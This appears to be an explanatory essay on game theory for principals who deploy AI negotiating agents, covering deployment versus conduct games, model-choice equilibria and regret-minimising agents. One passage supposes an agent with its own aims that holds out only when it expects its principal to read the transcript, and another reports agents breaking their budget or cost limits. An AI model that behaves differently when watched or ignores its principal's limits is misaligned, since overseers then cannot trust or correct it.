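# Can game theory describe the people who deploy AI agents they cannot predict?

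## Agents that act for people, and the two games this creates

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that takes actions for somebody instead of only answering questions. Game theory becomes relevant to AI agents when one person's agent deals with another's, for instance over the price of a car. The *principal* is the person or firm that deploys an agent and gains or loses by the result. An agent's *conduct* is what it does once deployed, which can differ from what the principal asked for.

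In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a small market of this kind, where a buyer's agent and a seller's agent haggled over real products such as cars and electronic devices. The buyer's agent had a written brief containing the retail price, a budget, the goal of getting the lowest possible price, and an order to reject any deal over budget. The seller's agent also knew an estimate of the wholesale cost and had orders not to go below it. The two traded offers for up to 30 rounds with no person in between. Some buyer agents overspent their budgets anyway, and some seller agents sold below cost. The study used models from 2025 and earlier, so its failure rates are weak evidence about current ones, but principals still write briefs and leave two agents to settle the deal.

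### A negotiation with four outcomes

A much simpler negotiation is enough to define the terms. Two principals, Ada and Ben, each send an agent to divide the gains from a deal. Each agent can be hard (hold out for most of the gains) or soft (accept a compromise). Each cell of the table lists Ada's payoff first and Ben's second.

| | Ben's agent is soft | Ben's agent is hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada's agent is soft** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
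| **Ada's agent is hard** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

A *payoff* is a number for how much a principal values an outcome, all things considered. If both agents are hard, the deal collapses and nobody gets anything. Game theorists call this pattern of payoffs Chicken or Snowdrift, and researchers have tested language models on it many times. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) used these same four numbers.

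A *best response* is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other side does. The best response to a soft rival is to be hard (5 beats 3), and the best response to a hard rival is to be soft (1 beats 0). So neither choice is dominant, meaning best whatever the other side does. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which everyone is already giving a best response, so nobody gains by changing only their own choice. The table has two equilibria, one with Ada's side hard and Ben's soft, and one with the reverse. Mutual softness gives each side 3, but it is not an equilibrium because either side could switch to hard and get 5.

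A player often does not know what the rival will do. The usual way to compare choices is then by *expected utility*, the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities. If Ada thinks Ben's agent is equally likely to be hard or soft, a hard agent is worth half of 5 plus half of 0 to her, which is 2.5. A soft agent is worth half of 3 plus half of 1, which is 2, so she should prefer a hard agent.

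Players can also randomise on purpose. A *mixed strategy* is a plan to pick each action with a stated probability, and the example has a third equilibrium in which both sides use one. Let *p* be the probability that the rival is hard. A side then expects 3(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 3 − 2*p*, from being soft and 5(1 − *p*) from being hard. The two are equal when *p* = 2/3. If each side is hard with probability 2/3, neither can do better by changing, and each expects 5/3. This is well below the 3 each would get if both were soft, because both sides are hard 4 times in 9.

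In the mixed equilibrium, each side's odds of playing hard have to keep the other side indifferent, so they depend on the other side's payoffs and not on its own. If Ada's payoff for being the only hard one rises from 5 to 8 and nothing else changes, her side still plays hard with probability 2/3, but Ben's side now plays hard with probability 5/6. Most people find this odd at first, because they expect Ada's side to play hard more often.

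### The conduct game and the deployment game

The table does not specify who the players are. If the agents are the players, their moves are hard and soft, and this is the *conduct game*. In the *deployment game*, the principals are the players, and their moves are choices of model, instructions or tools. Ada, for example, never picks hard or soft herself. She picks a brief ("be hard" or "be soft") or a model to send, and conduct follows from that choice more or less faithfully. The payoffs of the deployment game are whatever the principals can expect to receive after the agents have met.

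*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction under other names, with a "base game" between the models and a "meta game" between the deployers, whose moves are models. The paper tests ten openly downloadable models in five games, and the results in Chicken show why the choice of model can count as a strategic move. IBM's Granite model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) took the hard option in 96% of rounds, while the Granite models with 3 billion and 30 billion parameters never did. A principal who knows this and chooses between the 8-billion and the 3-billion model is in effect choosing whether to play hard or soft. Assuming the same rates held with Ada's and Ben's payoffs, sending the hard model against the soft one would give its principal 4.92 and the other principal 1.08. Two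 hard models would leave each principal with about 0.24.

Both the idea and the word "meta-game" have been used before. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), each user tells a learning program what the user wants, the programs play each other many times, and the users collect the results. The paper gives a condition under which telling one's own program the truth is an equilibrium, which implies that sometimes it isn't. In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), two parties choose models simultaneously, and the payoffs come from recorded games between those models. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) presents a formal delegation game that separates the agents' payoffs from the principals'. Economists had long studied human representatives under the name "strategic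 delegation".

*Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) treats the AI providers, rather than the principals, as the players above the agents. Each provider advises a whole population of clients and cares about their combined payoff. The paper proves that, for a game played once, this changes the possible equilibrium outcomes only if some provider advises clients on more than one side of the game. If one provider advised only buyers and another only sellers, the equilibria would be those of the original game. Ada and Ben are deployers, not providers, and "principal" always means the deployer.

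The distinction between the two games matters when an agent's conduct differs from its brief. If agents carried out their briefs perfectly, an agent told to "be hard" would play hard, the deployment game would have the same payoff table as the conduct game, and one could analyse either.

### Why a learned agent need not play like a rational player

In game theory, a rational player works out a best response from the payoffs and a belief about the rival. A language model's behaviour comes from training. Developers adjust billions of parameters until the model predicts text well, then adjust them further so that its answers score well with human raters or automatic graders. This training does not guarantee that the model will give a best response to a payoff table in a prompt. The three Granite models faced the same game, but only the middle one played recklessly, which their developer presumably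 did not intend.

Chance also enters when the model writes, because it draws each token (a word or a piece of a word) from a probability distribution. The same prompt can therefore lead to different conduct on different occasions. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested whether this randomness makes mixed strategies easy for six recent models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

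Foster's main game was a version of matching pennies. One player, Row, wants both choices to match, and the other, Column, wants them to differ. The only equilibrium is mixed. He then raised Row's prize for one of the two matches, up to eight times the base prize. As with Ada's 8 above, this should leave Row's odds at one half and shift only Column's. When the models reasoned in writing before answering, all six shifted Row's odds instead. At the highest prize, they chose the action with the larger prize in 95 to 99.7% of replies, which made Row's play almost completely predictable.

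Foster read a random sample of the written reasoning. In every sampled reply from two of the models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model worked out the equilibrium mix and then argued for a single action anyway, so ignorance of the theory does not fully explain the failure. In one reply, the model noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then wrote "But since I have to pick one," and picked the action with the big prize.

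A second task had no opponent. Foster told the models to choose one option with a stated probability and the other with the remainder. When the models reasoned in writing and the two probabilities were unequal, four of the six always chose the likelier option, and the other two did otherwise in roughly 1% of replies or fewer. One of the probabilities Foster used was 2/3, the number from the negotiation example. If Ada and Ben each instruct an agent to "be hard with probability 2/3", and the agents behave as those four models did, both agents will be hard every time and each principal will get 0 instead of 5/3. This is an inference, since Foster's task involved no negotiation.

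Ada can get round this by rolling a die herself and then sending a plain "be hard" or "be soft". If the agent obeys plain instructions, she can play the mixed strategy in the deployment game even though her agent cannot carry it out alone. All six models also came close to the stated probabilities when they had a random-number tool. The tool helped less in matching pennies, where some models often didn't use it when the prizes were unequal. A well-informed opponent could still have earned about 4 to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff against four of the six models.

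The wording of the brief also causes trouble, perhaps the most awkward kind for a principal, who has to choose some wording. When Foster set the prizes so that neither action had any advantage for Row, Gemma 4 chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies, and the three commercial models did so in at least 348 of 360. An opponent who has seen the prompt could therefore predict nearly every choice, even though the choices look like coin flips when averaged over both listing orders.

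Changing the story around a game can greatly change how a model plays it. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) re-examines an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 played Chicken under several descriptions with the same payoffs. When the prompt described a business meeting between chief executives, GPT-4 cooperated in none of 300 runs. When it described friends looking for a compromise, GPT-4 cooperated in about 297. The counts are approximate because Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues read them off published charts, and GPT-4 is several generations old. Foster's results on listing order suggest that newer models are still somewhat sensitive to how a game is presented, though he did not test changes of story.

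Some of the misconduct in such experiments may come from incomplete instructions. Foster's prompts described the earnings but never told the model to maximise them, and nobody was paid. A real principal would presumably say what the agent is for. I don't expect this to remove the problem, because the models also failed the second task, where the instruction was explicit and there was nothing to maximise.

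Agents can also behave in a regular way that looks nothing like sensible play. Lorè and colleagues had pairs of small models (7 to 9 billion parameters) play ten rounds with the negotiation example's payoffs, without messages between them. In 583 of 600 pairs where both agents were Qwen 2.5 7B, both switched their action after every round. In 88% of those pairs they switched in step, both soft in one round and both hard in the next. This gives each agent an average payoff of 1.5 a round, half of what it would have received if both had stayed soft. When the agents could exchange a sentence before each round, the rate of switching in this game fell from 99.5% to 12.6%. These models are weak by current standards, and larger ones may well not do this. But a principal with only the payoff table would hardly have predicted the alternation, or that exchanging a sentence before each round would mostly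 stop it.

There is a reasonable case, then, that game theory often fits the conduct game poorly when the agents are its players. The proposal examined here is to apply the theory to Ada and Ben instead. People do not always fit the theory either. Foster took his matching-pennies game from a 2001 experiment by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, in which 96% of the human subjects made the same choice as the models at the highest prize. But Ada does not have to play that game, or even the negotiation. She has to choose between a few briefs or a few models, based on what she expects each to bring her and what she expects Ben to send. The question is whether the theory fits people making that kind of choice when they often cannot tell what their agents will do.

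## The case for treating the people who deploy agents as the players

The argument for applying game theory to Ada and Ben, however oddly their agents behave, needs four premises:

1. There is a definite list of principals and of the options open to each.
2. Each combination of deployed agents fixes a probability for every possible outcome.
3. Each principal knows these probabilities, or chooses as if they did.
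4. Each principal chooses the option with the highest expected utility, given what the others choose.

If these hold, equilibrium analysis applies to the principals even if none of the agents is rational. The principals' options are the rows and columns of a payoff table, and the probabilities determine the average payoff in each cell. Principals who each pick their best option given the others' picks are in a Nash equilibrium by definition. This analysis treats the agents as game theorists treat the deck in poker, which affects who wins but isn't a player.

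IBM's Granite models can serve as an example. If Ada and Ben had to choose between the reckless 8-billion-parameter model and the 3-billion one that never played hard, and the models behaved as they did when Mammadli and colleagues tested them, the deployment game would look like this:

| | Ben sends the 3-billion model | Ben sends the 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada sends the 3-billion model** | 3, 3 | 1.08, 4.92 |
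| **Ada sends the 8-billion model** | 4.92, 1.08 | 0.24, 0.24 |

Ada's best response to the 3-billion model is the 8-billion one, which gets her 4.92 instead of 3, and her best response to the 8-billion model is the 3-billion one, which gets her 1.08 instead of 0.24. Leaving aside randomised choices, the game has two equilibria, even if neither model understands it. In each, one principal sends the reckless 8-billion model and the other sends the mild 3-billion one.

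In equilibrium, each principal's choice is the best one given what the others choose, so each has to be right about the other, which takes more than good reasoning. Ada and Ben could both know every payoff in this table and still both send the 8-billion model, each expecting the other to back down, and they would get 0.24 apiece. The argument is therefore strongest where a principal can correctly predict the other's choice, through long experience or because the other has a dominant choice.

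The words "as if", however, make the premise about knowledge easier to meet. A firm that tries several models and keeps whichever earns most may reach the best choice without calculating any probabilities. Mammadli and colleagues tested this with a program that picked a model each round and saw only its own results, never the rival's model or move. A simple trial-and-error method did better than more elaborate ones but worse than using the best single model throughout, so learning from results doesn't fully replace knowing the table.

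### The agent design game

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) build all four assumptions into one model in *Position*. They kept that model when they revised the paper in 2026 as *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*. They do not state the assumptions as premises or defend them one by one, so the list is a reconstruction of what their model requires.

The players in Madmon and Tennenholtz's game are "stakeholders", who each choose an agent, meaning some combination of model, prompt, tools and training. A payoff function gives each stakeholder's expected utility for every combination of agents. This utility is averaged over the agents' randomness and uncertainty about the surroundings, such as market conditions, and it can include the cost of running the model. Madmon and Tennenholtz then assume that the stakeholders are "rational and risk-neutral" and look for Nash equilibria.

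The most important step is putting the agents' randomness inside the payoff function. Only an agent's average payoff enters the table, so an agent that haggles well on Monday and badly on Tuesday causes no difficulty in principle. But the payoff function then has to contain everything that matters about how the agents behave, and the model takes that function as given.

"Risk-neutral" usually describes somebody who values a coin flip for $100 as highly as a certain $50. Many people and firms are more cautious, but a model can allow for this because payoffs need not be sums of money. If Ada dislikes risk, an analyst can count each extra dollar as worth a little less to her than the one before and then average these values as usual.

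In their first example, two parties send agents to bargain over a contract. Player 1 chooses between an expensive, high-quality model and a cheap one. Player 2 has the same choice and also decides whether to give the agent a tool that looks up market prices. Madmon and Tennenholtz chose formulas in which better models increase the total gains from the deal and more sophisticated designs cost more. The tool also increases the gains, but it shifts bargaining power to Player 2. The formulas give these payoffs, with Player 1's first:

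| | Player 1: expensive | Player 1: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 2: expensive, no tool** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **Player 2: cheap, no tool** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **Player 2: expensive, tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **Player 2: cheap, tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

The first number in each cell is Player 1's payoff and the second is Player 2's. In every row, the cheap model gives Player 1 more (4.84 against 3.91, 4.62 against 3.41, 4.05 against 2.82, and 3.90 against 2.51), so it is Player 1's dominant choice. In both columns, the cheap model with the tool gives Player 2 the most (5.04 in the left and 3.90 in the right), so it is dominant too. The only equilibrium is therefore the bottom right cell, where each player gets 3.90.

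Both players would have done better with expensive models and no tool, which would have given them 3.91 and 4.23. But either player could then gain by switching alone. Player 1 would get 4.84 with the cheap model, and Player 2 would get 5.04 with the cheap model and the tool. This is the pattern of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side's dominant choice leaves both worse off than if they had both chosen otherwise. It arises here partly because a player who buys the better model pays its full cost, while the other player takes a share of the extra gains.

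Both players have dominant choices, so neither needs to guess what the other will do, but each needs to know their own payoffs, sometimes quite precisely. When Player 1 sends the cheap model, the tool is worth only 0.05 to Player 2, who gets 3.90 with it and 3.85 without it. If Player 2 expected the cheap model and underestimated the tool's value by slightly more than 0.05, Player 2 would leave the tool out, and the payoffs would be 4.62 for Player 1 and 3.85 for Player 2. Madmon and Tennenholtz propose that a platform could produce the same result deliberately by banning the tool, which would raise the combined payoff from 7.80 to 8.47.

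The numbers in this example are invented. It shows that the four premises are consistent with each other and can yield a definite and somewhat unwelcome prediction, but it isn't evidence that real deployers choose this way or that anyone could fill in the table for real agents.

### Agents whose behaviour can be worked out in advance

The table is much easier to fill in when the agents are simple programs. Madmon and Tennenholtz trace the idea of agent design as a strategic choice to the tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, in which programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. A cooperative program did well only if its opponents' designers had not set out to exploit it. For some learning algorithms, mathematicians can prove how two of them will play against each other.

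In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan study agents that minimise *regret*. An agent's regret after *T* rounds is the difference between what the best single action would have earned it, had it played that action in every round, and what it actually earned:

*R* = max over *a* of Σ *u*(*a*, others' actions in round *t*) − Σ *u*(own action, others' actions in round *t*)

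Suppose Ada's agent negotiates with Ben's ten times. Ada's agent is soft every time, while Ben's is soft six times and hard four times. Ada's agent earns 6 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 22. Being hard every time would have earned it 6 × 5 = 30, so its regret is 8, or 0.8 a round. A regret-minimising agent is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. Many standard learning algorithms have this property, including some that resemble the bidding programs in online advertising.

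The definition of regret holds the other side's actions fixed, so it does not account for how Ben's agent would have responded if Ada's had been hard all along. An agent that minimises regret therefore does not try to influence its rival, but its user can influence the rival by giving their own agent false information.

Kolumbus and Nisan show this with two firms that produce the same good. If the firms produce *q*₁ and *q*₂, the market price is 1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂, and each unit actually costs 1/2 to make. Each firm tells its agent a cost, which may be false, and the agents then choose quantities repeatedly. In this kind of market, the average play of any regret-minimising agents converges to the unique Nash equilibrium of the game defined by the *reported* costs. If the firms report *x*₁ and *x*₂, firm 1's average output approaches (1 + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁)/3 as long as both agents produce something,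 and firm 2's formula is the same with the reports swapped. The firms can then calculate their true profits.

| Reported costs | Quantities | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 (both truthful) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 and 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 (firm 1 lies) | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 (both lie) | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 and 1/50 |

When firm 1 reports a cost of 3/8, its agent produces more than it would if the firm reported its true cost of 1/2. The extra output lowers the price, and firm 2's agent responds by cutting its own output from 1/6 to 1/8. Firm 1 gains more from that cut than it loses by overproducing, so its profit rises by 12.5%. Firm 2 has the same incentive to underreport its cost. In the only equilibrium between the firms, both report 2/5, and each earns 28% less than if both had told the truth.

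The premises hold well in this example. Each firm chooses which cost to report, and each pair of reports leads to a known long-run result. A firm does not need to know which algorithm its rival uses, provided the algorithm minimises regret. Only the firms think strategically, since the agents just reduce their regret. However, each firm must still correctly anticipate the other's report, although the other's true cost is private.

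The effect of misreporting depends on the game. In games that resemble matching pennies, Kolumbus and Nisan prove that users have reasons to misreport but end up, in equilibrium, with the same payoffs as if everyone had reported truthfully. In another example, misreporting leaves both users better off. A principal who looked only at the conduct game could not tell these cases apart.

Auctions are an example closer to practice. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and textbooks recommend bidding exactly what the item is worth to you. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, found that this advice can fail for someone instructing a learning agent. They simulated two agents using multiplicative weights, an algorithm that gradually raises the odds of choosing actions that have done well. One agent's user reported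 a value of 1 and the other's reported 0.5, and the first agent won almost every auction. The losing agent had little reason to bid its full 0.5, because every losing bid earns the same zero. Its bids spread over the whole range below 0.5, so the winner paid about 0.27 on average.

A user whose true value is 0.4, facing a rival with 0.5, always loses by telling the agent the truth. If the user claims a value of 1, the agent always wins and pays about 0.27 on average, which leaves the user about 0.13 ahead. First-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids, also reverse the usual result. People bidding for themselves should bid below their value, but Kolumbus and Nisan conclude that users should report their true values to their agents.

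Ada and Ben's negotiation is a harder case, even if their agents minimise regret. Such agents tend towards a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a pattern of joint play in which no agent would have earned more on average by sticking to one action. The market example has exactly one, so the agents have to end up there. Chicken has several, because it has several Nash equilibria and each counts as a coarse correlated equilibrium. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that whenever a finite game has more than one, there are regret-minimising algorithms whose average play never settles down. So Ada could not predict the outcome just from knowing that Ben's agent minimises regret. She would need to know which algorithm it uses, and probably to simulate it against her own.

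In the examples so far, the principals choose what to tell their agents. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026), two firms instead choose how fast their pricing algorithms learn. In the paper's numerical example, each firm earns 8 if both charge a high price and loses 1 if both charge a low one. A firm that undercuts alone earns 9, and its rival loses 3. The low price is therefore dominant. Each algorithm charges the high price with a probability that it steadily lowers, at a speed equal to its learning rate times half the current gain from undercutting. Both algorithms always reach the low price eventually. The firms choose learning rates to maximise their total profit along the way, counting earlier profits for more than later ones.

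A firm can earn more by slowing its algorithm's move to the low price, even though that price is its dominant choice. Charging the low price gains a firm 1 if its rival charges the high price (9 instead of 8) and 2 if its rival charges the low price (a loss of 1 instead of 3). So when firm 1's algorithm cuts its price quickly, firm 2's algorithm has more to gain from cutting and follows sooner, which shortens the profitable period of high prices. If both algorithms start with a 90% probability of charging the high price and firm 2 sets a learning rate of 1, firm 1's best rate is about 0.91. When both firms choose their rates strategically, they settle at about 0.48.

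Both algorithms then take roughly twice as long to reach the low price as they would at a rate of 1. Solving the paper's equations suggests that each firm's discounted profit is about 4.3 at the equilibrium rates, compared with about 2.5 if both had chosen 1. The firms' gain presumably comes from their customers.

The firms can calculate how the probability of a high price changes over time from the payoffs, the starting point and the two learning rates. Even when they know these odds, an equilibrium can fail to exist. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that if undercutting gains more against a high-price rival than against a low-price one, each firm always does better with a faster algorithm. There is then no best choice, and so no equilibrium, unless speed has an upper limit, in which case both firms choose that limit. A list of the firms' options must therefore include any limit on speed.

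No comparable proofs cover language models, and Foster and Lorè and colleagues had to run their models to find out how they played. An analyst can do the same and use the average results as the payoffs, which gives an *empirical game*. Madmon and Tennenholtz's revised paper includes one, based on records of 13 language models bargaining with each other. Each payoff is an average over many versions of the bargaining task. In the only equilibrium, Alice, who makes the first offer, sends Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob sends Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are now old, but the same method can be applied to newer ones. It assumes that the averages are close to what a particular principal would get in a particular deal, which is a much stronger assumption than any the market example needed.

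### Who counts as the principal

Ada both deploys her agent and receives the payoff. In practice, several parties often share these roles, which makes it less clear whom to list as a player.

Online advertising is an existing example. Advertisers enter their budgets and values on a website, and the auction platform often supplies the agent that bids for them, as Kolumbus and Nisan point out. The platform earns more when advertisers pay more, but Kolumbus and Nisan expect that if its agent served advertisers badly, another company would offer a better one. Until that happens, a model with only the advertisers as players could leave out the party that decides how the agents bid.

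An intermediary may also choose the language model. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) describes a client who pays a contractor, who then decides which model to use and how many tokens to use on the task. The contract has one adjustable number, α, between 0 and 1, and the contractor's best choice of model switches when α passes a threshold. The client benefits from the work but never picks a model. One can still describe this as a game between people, but the client's move is to set the contract, and predicting the result requires a theory of the contractor as well as of the agent.

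Perhaps the agent itself should count as a player after all. In *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) add an AI agent for each human player in an ordinary game. Chance selects the state of the world, and each person and each agent learns part of it. Each person then exchanges messages with their own agent, at some cost, before the people choose their actions. The agents have their own payoffs, which depend on the conversation and the state of the world but not on the game's outcome. Immorlica and colleagues justify this by saying that training leads an AI system to act as though it had preferences, which may differ from the user's and which the user does not control.

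Their example of delegated search shows what a user can do about such a difference. The user knows what they want but not which options are feasible, while the agent knows which options are feasible but not what the user wants. The user reports a utility function *u*′ to the agent, which returns the feasible option with the highest value of *u*′ minus γ, a penalty the developer has built in to keep the agent away from problematic results. A user who knows γ exactly and can report any function can report their true utility plus γ. The added γ cancels the penalty, so the agent finds what the user wants. If the user can make only certain reports and is unsure what is feasible, an exaggerated report may produce a bad result. Misreporting utility is the same kind of move as reporting a false production cost, except that the user is correcting for the developer's choices instead of influencing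 a rival.

In this model the human keeps a veto over anything that affects payoffs, so Ada's agent could bring her a draft deal but could not sign it. That veto is a good reason to keep treating her as a player, but not every deployment has one. The buying and selling agents that Zhu and colleagues studied settled prices with no human in between, and Immorlica and colleagues accept that agents with more freedom to act may need a different model. Still, if an agent's replies to each message have fixed and known odds, treating the agent as a player adds nothing to the four-premise argument, because the analyst can put those odds into the payoff table whether or not anyone calls them preferences.

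The companies that provide the models are the remaining candidates. Shaki and colleagues proved that these companies make no difference to a one-shot game unless one of them advises more than one side. A provider that advises only buyers, for example, gains nothing by coordinating them, because its clients never meet one another. The most it can do for each buyer is recommend a best response to what the sellers are doing, which a rational buyer would have chosen alone.

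A provider with clients on both sides is in a different position, because its clients often face each other. Shaki and colleagues describe a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one provider advises 90% of the clients on each side and another advises 10%. If both players cooperate, each gets −2, and if both defect, each gets −4. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −5. In the only equilibrium, the large provider tells all its clients to cooperate and the small one tells all its clients to defect. The large provider's clients average −2.3, and the small provider's clients, who mostly meet cooperators, average −0.4. Having more clients is a disadvantage in this game but an advantage in a coordination game that Shaki and colleagues also analyse.

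The same reasoning applies to the negotiation between Ada and Ben. Their payoffs add up to 6, or to 0 if both agents are hard. If one provider advised everyone in a large population of such pairs and cared about their combined payoff, it could advise them all to use soft agents. It could not raise the combined payoff by changing this advice, so this would be an equilibrium for the provider, with 3 for each client. It is not an equilibrium for Ada and Ben, because either could switch to a hard agent and get 5. This result is an inference from the model, and it depends on clients following the advice. Shaki and colleagues assume that they do, and present their work as a forward-looking theory, not a description of current deployments.

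A reasonable test, though none of these papers states it, is that a player is anyone whose choices respond to the other players' choices. A developer who trained a model last year and hasn't changed it since is part of the game's fixed conditions, and the odds already reflect the effects of the training. A provider that adjusts its model according to how its clients fare against other people's agents is a player, and so is a platform that tunes its bidding agent in response to what advertisers report. Ada and Ben remain players in all these cases as long as they can choose between agents, but a game that includes only them may give the wrong answer.

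### Options that nobody uses

It is also hard to list all the players' options. Users of bidding agents, for instance, may be able to pay each other. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) proves that second-price auctions are not stable once such payments are possible, whichever regret-minimising agents the users have. In the proof, tiny payments lead the losing agents to bid zero, so the bidder with the highest value gets the item for almost nothing. An analyst who listed only the values that users can report would miss this outcome.

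Adding or removing a single model can also change the result. In Madmon and Tennenholtz's empirical game, restricting both sides to Google's Gemini models would raise their combined payoff by about 11%, but only if the list left out Gemini 1.5 Flash. Including that model created a second equilibrium, in which both sides used it and their combined payoff was lower than with no restriction.

Shapira and colleagues found that a model can change the outcome even if nobody chooses it. In their game, Alice and Bob choose models and a regulator chooses the market rules. In one version, the regulator tries to make the outcome as fair as possible. In their main example, Alice and Bob start with four models and expected payoffs of 0.49 and 0.50. Alice then releases a fifth model, which both may use. Under the existing rules she would adopt it and fairness would fall, so the regulator changes the rules.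 Neither side then uses the fifth model, but Alice's expected payoff rises to 0.52 and Bob's falls to 0.46.

Shapira and colleagues compared more than 50,000 such releases, using the same records of 13 models. When a release moved the two payoffs in opposite directions, an unused model was the cause in up to about three cases in ten. These results were calculated from experimental data, not observed in a real market, and the effect requires a regulator who reacts to each release. Still, they mean that a list of the models people use may be too short and can go out of date whenever a developer releases a new model.

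## When the agent's behaviour is random but its odds are known

Suppose Ada and Ben have a complete list of their options and know the exact odds of everything their agents might do. One can still object that a player in a game chooses a strategy, while Ada seems to choose only a *lottery*, a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. If she tells her agent to "be hard", for example, she might get a hard agent nine times in ten and a soft one the rest of the time.

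Game theory has always allowed chance to affect the outcome of a player's choice. Nash illustrated his theory in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) with a simplified poker game in which three players each hold one card from a deck of high and low cards. He averaged over the possible deals and found a single equilibrium, in which the third player wins an average of 0.243 per hand from the other two.

So game theory can still describe principals whose agents behave randomly with known odds. But the randomness can change what the theory predicts, and sometimes what looks like randomness in an agent is really a choice.

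### Chance, deliberate mixing and an agent's own aims

Suppose Ada's agent has bargained hard in two negotiations out of three. Perhaps she always told it to bargain hard and it did the opposite a third of the time, in which case she chose a lottery over how the agent would behave. Perhaps it always obeyed, and she rolled a die each time to decide what to tell it, which would be a mixed strategy. Or perhaps the agent has aims of its own, such as finishing quickly, and held out only when it expected Ada to read the transcript, which would make it another player in the game.

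The record of conduct is the same in each case, but a change in circumstances affects each case differently. If Ben's payoff for being the only one to choose hard rises from 5 to 8, the probability that Ada's side chooses hard in the mixed-strategy equilibrium rises from 2/3 to 5/6. A fixed rate of disobedience does not change. An agent that wants to finish quickly has no reason to care about Ben's payoff, but it may well behave differently if Ada starts reading every transcript.

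A result can also depend on both chance and the agent's choice. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two actions. One costs the agent 0.8 and produces the result its principal wants with probability 0.9. The other is free and produces that result with probability 0.1. The result is worth about 1.56 to the principal. In a single round, an agent that gets nothing for the result takes the free action and succeeds 10% of the time. If the principal offers a bonus for success, the costly action raises the agent's chance of collecting it by 0.8, so that action becomes worthwhile once the bonus reaches 1. The success rate then rises to 90%, and the principal's expected payoff rises from 0.16 to 0.5 after paying the bonus.

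The remaining 10% of failures are due to chance, so no bonus would remove them. But an analyst who treated the original 10% success rate as a fixed property of the agent would have badly underestimated what a bonus could do.

### Why expected utility and equilibrium still apply

Take the simpler case in which the agents have fixed odds and no aims. Each pair of instructions then gives Ada a lottery over the four outcomes of the negotiation. Whether she can value it by its average payoff depends on her preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out the four conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made famous in 1944:

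- *Completeness*: she can compare any two lotteries.
- *Transitivity*: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- *Independence*: her preference between two lotteries stays the same if each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.

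If Ada's preferences meet these conditions, each outcome can be given a number so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher average. The payoffs in the example are numbers of this kind. The 3 for a compromise means that Ada finds a sure compromise as good as a lottery with a 60% chance of being the only hard side (worth 5) and a 40% chance of collapse (worth 0). If all her payoffs were doubled, or 7 were added to each, they would still describe the same preferences and her best responses would not change.

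The independence condition deals with the agents' mistakes. Let the *slip rate*, *e*, be the probability that an agent does the opposite of its instruction. An agent with a slip rate of 0.1 behaves exactly as if it followed its instruction 80% of the time and tossed a coin the other 20%. The coin toss has the same odds whatever Ada says, so by independence she can ignore it and choose the instruction she would prefer if the agent were certain to follow it.

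All four conditions have critics. Continuity fails if a firm regards some outcome as so terrible that it would accept no chance of it, however small. The firm then can't put an ordinary number in that outcome's cell of the table. This seems a minor worry for prices and delivery dates, but it is more serious if the agent could do something ruinous.

Once there are numbers in the cells, Nash's theorem applies. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, provided the players may randomise. A finite game has a finite number of players, a finite list of options for each, and a payoff for every player from every combination of options. Each payoff can be either a guaranteed result or an average over an agent's slips.

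His proof uses a rule for revising the players' plans. Suppose Ada and Ben each say "be hard" half the time, and their agents' slip rate is 0.1. Against a rival who is hard half the time, a hard agent is worth 0.5 more than a soft one. Saying "hard" therefore beats saying "soft" by 80% of 0.5, or 0.4, and beats Ada's current plan by 0.2. The rule adds this 0.2 to the weight on "hard" and rescales the weights to sum to 1, so the new weight on "hard" is (0.5 + 0.2)/1.2, or about 0.58. Ben's plan changes in the same way.

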